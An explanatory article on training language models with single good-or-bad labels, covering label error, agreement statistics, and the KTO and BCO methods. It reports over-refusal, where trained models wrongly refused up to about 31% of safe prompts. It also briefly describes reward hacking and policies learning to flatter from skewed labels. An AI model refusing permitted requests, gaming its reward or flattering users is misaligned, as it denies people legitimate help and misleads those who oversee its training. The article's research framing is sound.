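# Good-or-bad labels on single outputs as alignment data: where they come from and how their errors affect training

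## What a good-or-bad label is and how it can be wrong

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it first on a very large body of text and then, usually, on examples of requests with suitable answers. Next, they train it on feedback. People, or programs that stand in for them, judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they approve of more likely. Much of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers and users intend, happens at this stage and depends heavily on the quality of the judgements.

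The simplest judgement is a binary label, which marks one output to one prompt (the text that the model received) as good or bad. Papers also use the terms "desirable" and "undesirable", or "thumbs-up" and "thumbs-down". Hired annotators produce these labels in bulk. Users produce them by pressing a button under an answer, and a program produces one by running tests on code and recording a pass or a fail. Developers can also split an existing comparison between two outputs into two labels. All of these sources produce some wrong labels, and a model in training has no independent way to tell them from correct ones.

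### The record, beside a preference pair

Binary labels are related to a better-known format, the preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a record of which one a judge preferred. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a documentation page for the company's library for training language models, illustrates both formats with a toy example.

| | Preference pair | Binary label |
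|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The sky is | The sky is |
| Output | "blue" (chosen), "green" (rejected) | "blue" |
| Judgement | "blue" is better than "green" | True, meaning good |

A single label lacks the comparison that a pair contains. An excellent answer and a barely acceptable one may both be marked good, with no record of which is better. Consistent with this loss, the documentation offers a conversion from pairs to single labels but not the reverse.

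Even a thousand preference pairs may not show whether any of the outputs was acceptable. The usual mathematical model of such pairs, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each output a hidden score r and sets the probability that A beats B to σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. This depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves the predicted preference unchanged. A binary label records whether an output was acceptable, at least by the labeller's own standard.

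Good-or-bad labels are practical to collect because they need only one output per prompt. A person using a chat product normally sees one answer, and pressing a button on that answer makes a complete record. In *KTO*, which introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method for training on binary labels, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe such data as "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect in the real world". That is plausible, but they assumed it and did not measure it. Their experiments used preference datasets that they had converted into binary labels.

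### Two ways to train on labels

One way to use these labels is to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. The developer trains it as a classifier. It gives each labelled record a score r, and σ(r) is its estimate of the probability that the label is good. The training penalty is −log σ(r) when the label is good and −log(1 − σ(r)) when the label is bad, so confident wrong predictions receive the largest penalties. The developer then uses the reward model to train the policy, the language model they ultimately want to improve. The policy writes outputs for a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores.

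Without a constraint, this last step can ruin the policy's writing while raising its score, so developers subtract a penalty for drift. Training maximises the policy's average reward minus β times a measure of how far its output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Most published work trains the reward model on pairs of outputs. With binary labels, developers replace the pairwise loss with the classifier loss and can leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

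The other route trains the policy directly on the labels, with no separate reward model. It uses an implied reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces output y for prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability of doing so. The implied reward is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to produce y, and negative when it is less likely. Training raises the implied reward for outputs marked good and lowers it for outputs marked bad. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does this with a loss function modelled on how people weigh gains and losses.

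A more literal version, in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024), puts the implied reward directly into the classifier loss given above. The paper relates this loss to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on pairs. For a good output with implied reward s and a bad one with implied reward t, DPO's loss is −log σ(s − t), and the classifier's loss on the two is −log σ(s) − log σ(−t). The classifier's loss is always larger, because (1 + e^(−s))(1 + e^t) equals 1 + e^(t−s) plus two positive terms. Reducing the classifier loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though training never compares the two outputs directly. The proof assumes that the good and bad outputs answer the same mix of prompts.

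Direct training has since spread beyond ordinary language models. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapted KTO to models that refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it left to right. It reported strong gains when outputs were scored by an automatic judge, but only modest gains on other tasks.

A wrong label affects direct training differently from training that uses a reward model. In direct training, it pushes the probability of the labelled output, and of similar outputs, in the wrong direction. A reward model trained on wrong labels then scores outputs that no labeller saw. If the errors share a pattern, the reward model can learn it as a rule, and the policy can then raise its score by exploiting that rule without writing anything better, which researchers call reward hacking.

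### Why a label may mislead

The simplest cause of a wrong label is a slip. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, lists sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and technical faults in the interface as examples. A labeller might skim a long answer, miss the mistake in its last paragraph and mark it good. Labellers would normally correct a slip after a second look, and *VariErr NLI* (2024) builds a procedure on this. Annotators explain their labels and later judge whether the explanations, including their own, hold up. A label counts as an error if it fails this check by the annotator who gave it.

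Rechecking a label does not help when the criterion is vague. Labellers told to mark helpful answers as good must decide for themselves whether a correct answer inside five paragraphs of padding is helpful. Two careful people can consistently decide this in opposite ways, and the resulting file will not record the standard either of them used. Numerical ratings do not solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the cut-off between good and bad. Jung and colleagues made binary labels from the helpfulness scores in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated outputs, by treating a score of 5 as a thumbs-up and everything below it as a thumbs-down. An answer that scored 4 therefore got the same label as the worst answers in the set.

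Real disagreement about what is good can survive a clear criterion and careful labellers. Readers may understand an answer about drug doses in the same way and still differ on whether its frankness is useful or reckless. This seems to be common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* relays an analysis of two public feedback datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement, while pure annotation error explained fewer than 25% of those cases. If disagreement stood at exactly 30%, visible error would account for less than 7.5% of all examples. (The datasets hold comparisons and ratings, so the figures carry over to binary labels only loosely, and an error that all the raters share would not show up as disagreement at all.)

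Researchers have not settled how to treat such variation. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) finds that some work treats it as informative and other work treats it mainly as noise, while machine learning has long assumed a single true label. Labellers disagree systematically even on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers once thought objective. The choice matters for training because a binary label cannot record a split verdict. If 60% of competent readers approve of an output, a single labeller will mark it bad four times in ten, even if nobody makes a mistake. A majority vote over many readers will mark it good, just as it would an output everybody liked. The policy cannot learn from either label that the output was contentious, and calling the minority's labels errors assumes that the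 majority is right, which is the point in dispute.

The last cause, selection, can mislead a classifier even when every label is right. Jung and colleagues describe a deployed model that writes well and codes badly. Its thumbs-up records will be mostly writing prompts, and its thumbs-down records mostly coding prompts. A classifier trained on these records can do well by rating all code as bad, which is useless for telling good code from bad.

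To correct for this, they weight each thumbs-down record by p⁺(x)/p⁻(x), the frequency of its prompt among thumbs-up records divided by its frequency among thumbs-down records. A type of prompt that is four times as common among thumbs-down records as among thumbs-up records gets a weight of one quarter. Since the true frequencies are unknown, they estimate the ratio with a small text-embedding model and a logistic regression. They report better results than rival methods on three datasets, though they built these from UltraFeedback scores rather than real button presses. The correction also assumes that the two sets of records differ only in their mix of prompts, so it cannot correct a sample in which, for example, only irritated users press either button.

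Labels can also be wrong because a developer treats missing feedback as negative. Suppose users press thumbs-up on some of the answers they like and ignore the rest, and the developer labels every ignored answer bad. The good labels are then mostly correct, but many of the answers labelled bad are good. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) points out that when only one class contains errors, the task amounts to learning from positive and unlabelled examples, a problem with its own literature. A developer who recognises this can at least treat ignored answers as unlabelled rather than bad.

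### Random and systematic error

The pattern of label errors matters as much for training as their number. Label error is random if, among outputs of the same true quality, it doesn't depend on their content. The flip rate measures random error as the probability that a label is the opposite of the correct one. This rate often differs between good and bad outputs. A false-negative label marks a good output as bad, and a false-positive label marks a bad output as good.

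Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad. The labeller marks 10% of the bad ones as good and 5% of the good ones as bad.

| | Marked good | Marked bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Bad outputs | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

Suppose a labeller checks 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are bad, and marks as bad 90% of the bad outputs and 5% of the good ones. The labeller is right 94.5% of the time, yet 45 of the 135 outputs it marks bad, a third, are good. Only 10 of the 865 it marks good, about 1.2%, are bad. The bad labels are less reliable because good outputs far outnumber bad ones, so even a small error rate on good outputs produces many false bad labels. If 500 of the outputs were bad, the same labeller would mark 475 as bad and be wrong about only 25 of them. If 20 were bad, it would mark 67 as bad and be wrong about 49. So as a model improves,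 bad labels on its outputs become less reliable, even if the labeller's error rates stay the same. Developers often give the rarer class extra weight in training, which also gives extra weight to its labelling errors.

Random error is nevertheless the milder kind. If labels on good outputs are flipped at rate g and labels on bad outputs at rate b, an output with probability m of being good is labeled good with probability b + (1 − g − b)m. With the rates in the table this is 0.10 + 0.85m, which rises with m, so outputs that are more likely to be good still receive more good labels on average. This holds only when the two flip rates sum to less than 1, a condition given in *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a gamma-ray astronomy paper that involves the same mathematics. If the rates sum to exactly 1, the labels contain no information, and if they sum to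 more than 1, outputs that are more likely to be good receive fewer good labels on average. Anyone who knows the two rates can also correct the training loss for them.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that classifiers also keep their order of accuracy when every label has the same probability η, below one half, of being flipped. A classifier whose true error rate is R disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)R. At η = 0.1, a classifier that is wrong on 5% of outputs disagrees with 14% of the labels, and one that is wrong on 20% disagrees with 26%. The better classifier still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 15 percentage points to 12, so identifying it takes more data, which is the main drawback of random error in this theory. These results are about classifiers, and random errors may do more harm when a policy actively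 searches for high scores.

Systematic errors depend on some feature of the output, the prompt or the labeller. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) lets the rate of wrong labels vary with the features of the item, and shows that the harm depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are. Suppose a labeller passes 60% of bad answers that flatter the user but only 10% of bad answers that do not, and rejects 5% of good answers of either kind. A flattering answer with a 20% chance of being good is then labelled good with probability 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.67. A plain answer with a 60% chance of being good is labelled good with probability 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61. The labels therefore rank the worse answer higher, and collecting more of them from the same labeller will only reinforce the wrong order.

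The same cause of misleading labels can produce both random and systematic errors. Slips are often random, but they become systematic when a labeller tires on long answers and makes more of them there. Vague criteria tend to cause systematic errors, because people interpret them in a consistent way.

### Measuring agreement

Developers seldom know the true quality of an output, so they cannot read flip rates off their data. What they can do is give the same outputs to two labellers and count how often the labels match. The raw percentage flatters labellers when one label is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

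κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall shares of good and bad. Suppose two raters each label 90% of outputs good and agree on 90% of all outputs. By chance, they would both say good 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say bad 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

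Statisticians have argued since the 1980s about whether a drop like the one from 90% to 0.44 is fair. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary specialists who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. A kappa from a dataset with few bad outputs is therefore not comparable with one from a balanced dataset.

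Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each class. In the real data, agreement was 94% for passes and 22% for failures, so the low kappa reflected a real weakness in agreement on failures, the rare class. The same calculation for the two raters above gives 94% for good outputs and 50% for bad ones, and the 50% is the relevant figure if the labels are meant to find harmful outputs.

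Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who have both judged every output. Labelling projects often split the work among many raters who each see only some of the outputs. Krippendorff's alpha suits these projects because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Social scientists commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, though these cut-offs are conventions.

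Neither statistic measures whether the labels are correct. Two labellers with the flip rates of the 1,000-output example who make their mistakes independently would agree on about 90% of outputs, with a kappa of about 0.56. Many readers would take that kappa as a sign of mediocre work, although each labeller is right 94.5% of the time. If both made exactly the same mistakes, kappa would be a perfect 1, but a third of the outputs they marked bad would still be good.

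## Labels made by splitting preference pairs: the KTO experiments

The best-known evidence that a language model can learn from good-or-bad labels comes from experiments with labels derived from preference pairs. When Ethayarajh and colleagues developed KTO, the standard public feedback datasets held preference pairs, so they split each pair into two examples, labelling the preferred output desirable and the other undesirable. This turned n pairs into 2n labelled examples. They call the assumption behind this step "naive" and expect that a more careful conversion would give better results. Hugging Face's implementation of KTO now splits pairs this way automatically whenever a user supplies them, according to its manual, *KTO Trainer*.

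### How a correct comparison becomes a wrong label

Splitting a preference pair can produce wrong labels even when the judge compares the outputs correctly. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, and the two outputs are "100 °C" and "100 °C, or 212 °F". A judge who likes the extra detail prefers the second, so the split labels the first undesirable, even though it is correct. When both outputs are bad, the split causes the opposite error. If a user asks for sources on a medical question, and one output invents five references while the other invents two, a sensible judge prefers the second. The split then labels an answer with two invented references as desirable.

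These errors could be very common. Assume that each output in a pair is good with probability m, independently of the other, and that the judge always prefers a good output to a bad one. A good output then receives a bad label only when its partner is also good and wins, which happens with probability m/2. A bad output receives a good label with probability (1 − m)/2. For 100 pairs, or 200 outputs, this gives:

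| Share of outputs that are good | Good outputs labelled bad | Bad outputs labelled good | Share of bad labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 of 40 | 64 of 160 | 4% |
| 50% | 25 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 25% |
| 80% | 64 of 160 | 4 of 40 | 64% |

When a strong model wrote the outputs, most of the bad labels may therefore be false. Under these assumptions, the two flip rates always add up to one half. Because this sum is below 1, the labels still carry information about quality.

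The calculation treats the result between two good outputs as a coin toss, but in practice length, formatting or tone may decide it. A judge that slightly prefers long answers will give most of the undesirable labels in such pairs to the shorter answer. Splitting the pairs then turns a tie-breaking preference into a systematic error, with good answers labeled bad for being short.

For numerical ratings, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest combining a threshold with weights. Scores above the threshold become desirable, scores below it become undesirable, and more extreme scores get more weight. On a scale from 1 to 5 with a threshold of 3, for example, a developer could give scores of 1 and 5 a weight of 2, give scores of 2 and 4 a weight of 1, and leave out the 3s. This keeps some of the information that a bare cut-off, like the one Jung and colleagues used, discards. However, the developer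 still has to choose the threshold, and a rater who never gives less than a 4 would still produce only good labels.

### The KTO loss, term by term

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, become less sensitive to further changes as outcomes move away from that point, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. In their experiments, Kahneman and Tversky found that the median person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO applies the same kind of value curve to a model's outputs.

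The first ingredient is the implied reward introduced earlier, here without the factor β:

r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Each additional unit means that the policy has become e (about 2.7) times likelier to produce the output. The loss then assigns a value v to each labelled output:

- for a desirable output, v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀))
- for an undesirable output, v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r))

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D or λ_U according to the label. Subtracting v from λ serves only to keep the loss from going below zero. Training reduces the loss by raising r above z₀ for desirable outputs and lowering it below z₀ for undesirable ones.

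If β = 0.1, both weights are 1, and an output has r = 10 when z₀ = 4, then β(r − z₀) is 0.6 and σ(0.6) is about 0.65. The output then adds about 0.35 to the loss if its label is good and 0.65 if its label is bad.

In theory, the reference point z₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average of r over outputs that the policy would write. It rises as the policy drifts from the reference model. If the policy becomes more likely to produce a desirable answer merely because it writes in that style for every prompt, z₀ rises as well and the loss barely improves. A policy that learns what makes the particular answer good can raise r without raising z₀ as much.

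Sampling fresh outputs from the policy at every step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues use a shortcut to estimate z₀. Within each small batch, they pair each prompt with the next prompt's output, and the last prompt with the first output. They average r over these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero. The correctly matched outputs would give a poor estimate because people often chose them as clear examples of good or bad, and their rewards are unusually large. The estimate from mismatched pairs is biased, as the paper acknowledges, and noisy in small batches. Hugging Face advises processing at least four examples at a time. Each training step treats z₀ as a constant and does not optimize it directly.

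**The coefficient β** sets how quickly the value curve flattens on either side of z₀. With a large β, an output soon counts as good enough or bad enough and stops influencing training, which keeps the policy near the reference model. The paper recommends 0.1 as a default. It suggests lower values for a model that has already trained on the same data and up to 0.5 for one that has already had alignment training.

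**The weights λ_D and λ_U.** These set the relative importance of desirable and undesirable examples. Both are 1 by default, so standard KTO does not include the loss aversion of the theory it is named after. When the classes differ in size, the authors recommend choosing the weights so that

1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and λ_U = 1, λ_D should lie between 10 and 15. The rule comes from experiments, and it gives good examples slightly more total weight than bad ones, the reverse of loss aversion. The authors suppose that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and they suggest tilting the ratio the other way for goals such as preventing toxic output. Hugging Face gives a narrower range, from 1 to 4/3.

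The choice of λ_D can matter even within the recommended range. On a dataset with equal numbers of good and bad labels, raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33 lowered the score on a reasoning test from 52.6 to 45.4.

### What the experiments found

An early result in the same paper suggested that crude labels might be enough. The researchers ran a simplified version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on stored data, with a reward of +1 for every preferred output and −1 for every rejected one. It did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. It was also sensitive to its settings, so they looked for a better loss.

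They then compared KTO with DPO on UltraFeedback. They started both methods from the same 7-billion-parameter model, already trained on example answers, and made one pass through the data. They also ran KTO on only one output from each pair, which halved the data and meant that no prompt appeared with both a good and a bad answer.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | KTO | KTO, one output per prompt |
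|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TyDi QA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (wins according to an AI judge) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

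KTO beats DPO by a wide margin in mathematics and reasoning, barely leads in general knowledge and programming, and scores lower on TyDi QA. It kept most of the gains when trained on one output per prompt. DPO changed no score by much more than two points from its starting value, so part of the gap may exist because the DPO run learned little, and the 13.5-point lead on GSM8K is a poor guide to how much KTO would help elsewhere.

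A second experiment used OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The competing answers were written independently, so keeping only one per prompt comes closer to data that was never paired. This cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 judged each trained model's outputs against the dataset's own answers. The KTO model trained on all the data won 65.2% of the time, the KTO model trained on one answer per prompt won 63.1%, and the DPO model won 60.0%. The margins of error are nearly four points on each side and overlap, so although the paper presents the 63.1% as a win over DPO, it is safer to conclude that KTO did about as well as DPO while using much less data.

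Human judges saw a larger difference between the methods, and theirs was statistically significant. Paid annotators compared each model's outputs with the dataset's answers for 214 prompts per method. They preferred the KTO model's output 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%. The annotators agreed with GPT-4 on only about two-thirds of the individual comparisons, so the automatic win rates in this literature are rough measures.

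The third experiment tested unequal classes by training Llama-7B with KTO after randomly discarding up to 90% of the desirable examples. At 90%, one desirable example remained for every ten undesirable ones. The researchers set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1, so the total weight of the desirable examples was 4/3 that of the undesirable ones. The resulting model still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the pairs. Most undesirable outputs no longer had a preferred counterpart in the data, so KTO could not have depended on seeing both halves of a pair.

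Weights this large amplify the effect of false labels, which the experiment did not measure. If 5 of 100 remaining desirable labels were false, they would influence the policy as strongly as 67 ordinary undesirable examples. Discarding records at random also leaves the mix of prompts and the error rate among the remaining labels roughly unchanged, unlike selection in a real product.

Good examples seem to be more valuable than bad ones. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* reports a similar test in which its version of KTO benefited more from desirable examples than from undesirable ones. Hugging Face notes that some users have trained successfully on only one kind of label, and recommends a conservative learning rate (the size of each training step) when all the examples are bad.

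All three experiments removed the pairing from the data, but the labels still came from comparisons. An output was labeled undesirable because it had lost to another output. The results support the claim that KTO can use data without pairs, but the experiments did not test how well it works with labels from people who judged each answer on its own, since those people would make different mistakes from people comparing two answers.

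### Two arguments about noisy labels

Splitting pairs discards information and adds false labels, so it is surprising that KTO ever beats a method that trains on the intact pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two theoretical explanations that involve noise.

KTO gives little weight to examples far from the reference point. The update from an example is proportional to σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)), where z = r − z₀. This factor is 0.25 when βz = 0 and about 0.0066 when βz = −5, roughly 38 times smaller. Suppose an annotator has marked a bad answer as good, but the rest of the data has trained the policy to avoid such answers. The answer then has a very low implied reward, so the wrong label has almost no effect under KTO. Under the ordinary classifier loss, −log σ(βz), the corresponding factor is 1 − σ(βz), which is 0.993 at βz = −5, close to its maximum of 1.

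However, KTO cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a difficult example. An excellent but unusual answer, of a kind the policy has learned to avoid, also ends up far below the reference point and gradually stops affecting training. *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* acknowledges this and warns that KTO may underfit, meaning that it fails to learn real patterns in the data. The paper suggests using a lower β and making more passes through the data. A lower β lets difficult examples affect training for longer, but it does the same for mislabelled ones.

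At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so r and z₀ are both zero and every example, mislabelled or not, has the largest possible factor. A wrong label loses influence only after other examples have moved the policy a long way in the opposite direction. With β = 0.1, βz = −5 means an implied reward 50 units below the reference point. This is plausible for a long answer, because r adds up over all the word pieces (tokens) and an average drop of 0.1 per token over 500 tokens is enough, but it would be an enormous change for a one-line answer. The protection also depends on wrong labels being a minority among similar outputs. If most flattering answers are labelled good, the policy learns to flatter, and the few correct bad labels may be the ones that lose influence.

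One result in the paper is consistent with the argument. When the researchers replaced KTO's value curve with a logarithmic one, which does not flatten for examples on the wrong side of the reference point, the GSM8K score fell from 53.5 to 42.5 and the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 43.2. But changing the curve changes more than the treatment of wrong labels, and the researchers did not vary the amount of noise. (With equal weights, flipping all labels at one rate below one half only shrinks the average loss's slope, a separate and better understood form of tolerance.)

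The second argument, Theorem 4.3 in the paper, is about people who contradict each other. A prompt has exactly two possible outputs, A and B. A share p of the judges, more than half, prefers A, and the rest prefer B. The theorem states that the policy that minimises DPO's loss will nevertheless favour B if

p^(1/β) π_ref(A) < (1 − p)^(1/β) π_ref(B)

The condition follows from DPO's optimum, in which the odds of A against B are the reference model's odds multiplied by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so DPO favours the minority's choice if the reference model makes B more than about 58 times as likely as A. At the same β, the multiplier is about 1.5 for a 51% majority and about 3.5 billion for a 90% majority. The problem is therefore realistic mainly when opinion is closely divided or β is large.

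By contrast, the theorem shows that a KTO update increases the likelihood of A relative to B if λ_D = λ_U and the reference point stays fixed during the update. The paper concludes from this that KTO has better worst-case behaviour when feedback conflicts.

This comparison is less favourable to KTO than it sounds, because it compares DPO's optimum with the direction of KTO's next update. Suppose the reference model makes B 100 times likelier than A. At DPO's optimum, B is still about 1.7 times likelier, but the probability of A has risen from 1% to 37%. DPO has moved strongly towards the majority preference, but A remains less likely than B because the objective also favours staying near the reference model, a compromise the developer chose by setting β = 0.1.

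In the same two-output setting, KTO's update favours A however likely A already is. The updates become smaller but never reach a balance point, so with enough training a 60–40 division of opinion would become a policy that almost always writes A. Real training moves the policy in that direction but ends long before it gets there. The KTO paper acknowledges that KTO with equal weights resolves contradictions in favour of the majority, that many theories of fairness would reject this, and that public feedback datasets do not represent the wider population to begin with. It also warns that users' preferences may become more uniform if many people use models trained in this way.

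The paper bases its practical advice on these two arguments. KTO is the natural choice for data that is already binary, especially if the classes are unequal. For pairs, DPO should do better when the data has little noise and few contradictions, and KTO when it has more. This prediction is reasonable, but the paper's evidence for it is mostly that KTO did well on public datasets that the authors believe are noisy, and they did not measure the noise.

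### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung and colleagues developed a similar method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), without drawing on psychology. BCO starts from the classifier loss described earlier, which uses the implied reward (including β) as the logit, the number that σ turns into a probability. It adds two refinements that make this loss a better substitute for DPO's.

One refinement, the reward shift, subtracts a constant δ from both rewards, which can reduce the gap between the classifier's loss and DPO's. For a good output with implied reward s and a bad one with implied reward t, this gap depends on e^(−s) + e^t. Suppose s = 3 and t = 1. DPO's loss is already small because the outputs are in the right order, but the plain classifier still penalises the bad output heavily because its reward is above zero. The gap term is about 2.77. Subtracting δ doesn't change the difference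 between the rewards, so DPO's loss stays the same, but the gap term becomes e^(−(s−δ)) + e^(t−δ). This is smallest when δ is halfway between s and t. With δ = 2, it falls to about 0.74.

Since unpaired data has no individual s and t to average, BCO sets δ to the midpoint between the average reward of all good outputs and the average reward of all bad ones, and updates it during training. Much like z₀ in KTO, δ moves the dividing line between good and bad away from zero. KTO estimates that line from mismatched outputs, BCO from the labelled outputs, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* from the average reward of the current batch.

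The researchers tested the shift on paired datasets, where good and bad labels cover the same prompts. On Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, KTO improved win rate only about half as much as DPO did. The plain classifier also did worse than DPO, but adding the shift improved it markedly. With the shift, the classifier outperformed DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset.

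The other refinement weights bad labels by how often their prompts occur among the good ones, to deal with good and bad labels that come from different prompts. To test it, the researchers took good labels mostly from conversations that users had shared and bad labels mostly from a collection of standard language tasks. They varied the share of the data in which a prompt had both kinds of label. When that share was only a quarter, training with KTO, or with BCO without the weighting, made the model worse than its starting point on the language tasks, the source of most of the bad labels. BCO with the weighting stayed above the starting point. The labels were as accurate as in the original dataset, so the damage came from which prompts had received which label.

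They also tested a small model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, measuring how often it beat answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 12.18% |
| With reward shift | 13.75% |
| With prompt weighting | 14.84% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.16% |

On two other simulated datasets, KTO did not improve this small model. The researchers suggest that KTO may need a stronger starting model when good and bad labels come from different prompts. But they trained every method at a learning rate of 1e-6, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times the best learning rate for DPO. Some of KTO's shortfall could therefore come from the learning rate.

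The weighting is not fully reliable either. In one variant, the researchers applied the inverse weight to the good labels instead, which in principle corrects the same mismatch. This variant gave the best result of any method on one dataset but did worse than no weighting on another.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly not reproduced a large advantage for KTO when both methods are trained on the same data. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used six methods to train three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on versions of UltraFeedback. A recent AI judge scored the results out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

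| Model | Starting model | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.31 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.28 |

Each score is based on only 80 turns, and the scores are so close to each other and to those of the starting models that they give no reason to prefer either method. The starting models had already been through extensive instruction training, which may be why training on UltraFeedback changed their scores so little. The researchers also found that KTO made it easier to distinguish preferred from rejected answers using the models' internal activity, while DPO made it harder in the Llama and Qwen models. This difference did not show up in the quality of the answers.

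KTO may have a clearer advantage when the outputs in a pair are almost identical. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists (2025)* used examples of models calling external software, in which a correct and an incorrect call might differ only in the value of one parameter. During DPO training, the probability of the incorrect calls fell, as intended, but so did the probability of the correct ones. DPO's loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two. KTO's loss, by contrast, favors raising the reward of each desirable output above the reference point. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the rewards of desirable and undesirable outputs also fall together under KTO when the learning rate is too high.

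The most informative comparison separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the data it can use. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to respond safely to Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. Each unsafe prompt had a good output, which was a refusal written with GPT-4o, and a bad one, which was the model's original response. Each safe prompt had only a single good response, which DPO cannot use. The researchers first trained all the models below on example answers.

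| Further training | Toxic responses to unsafe prompts | Safe prompts wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| DPO, pairs only | 8.1% | 24.0% |
| KTO, same pairs split into labels | 8.4% | 30.6% |
| KTO, with the unpaired safe examples added | 8.7% | 1.0% |

Models trained with KTO refused even more harmless requests than models trained with DPO on the same data. Every good label in the pairs belonged to a refusal, so a model could fit the data by refusing everything, and both methods pushed models in that direction. Adding good labels on ordinary answers to safe prompts almost eliminated the problem. KTO helped because it could train on those added examples, but its loss did not protect against one-sided labels.

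Lim and colleagues also found KTO unstable when they skipped the initial training on example answers. Partway through KTO training, the divergence between the policy and the reference model jumped, and rewards on unsafe examples fell while those on other examples oscillated. They think the jump made the model learn mostly from good examples and little from bad ones. This is plausible given how the loss works. When the reference point z₀ rises suddenly, an undesirable output whose reward has not changed is further below it and has less influence, while desirable outputs that were well above it are now closer and have more.

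Their modified version, KTO-S, replaces r − z₀ with r + z₀ when the reward is positive and leaves it unchanged when the reward is negative. Divergence then always flattens the curve instead of sometimes steepening it. Training became smoother, but the final models were not clearly better. With initial training, KTO-S wrongly refused 4.1% of safe prompts, compared with 1.0% for ordinary KTO, while the two produced toxic responses at nearly the same rate.

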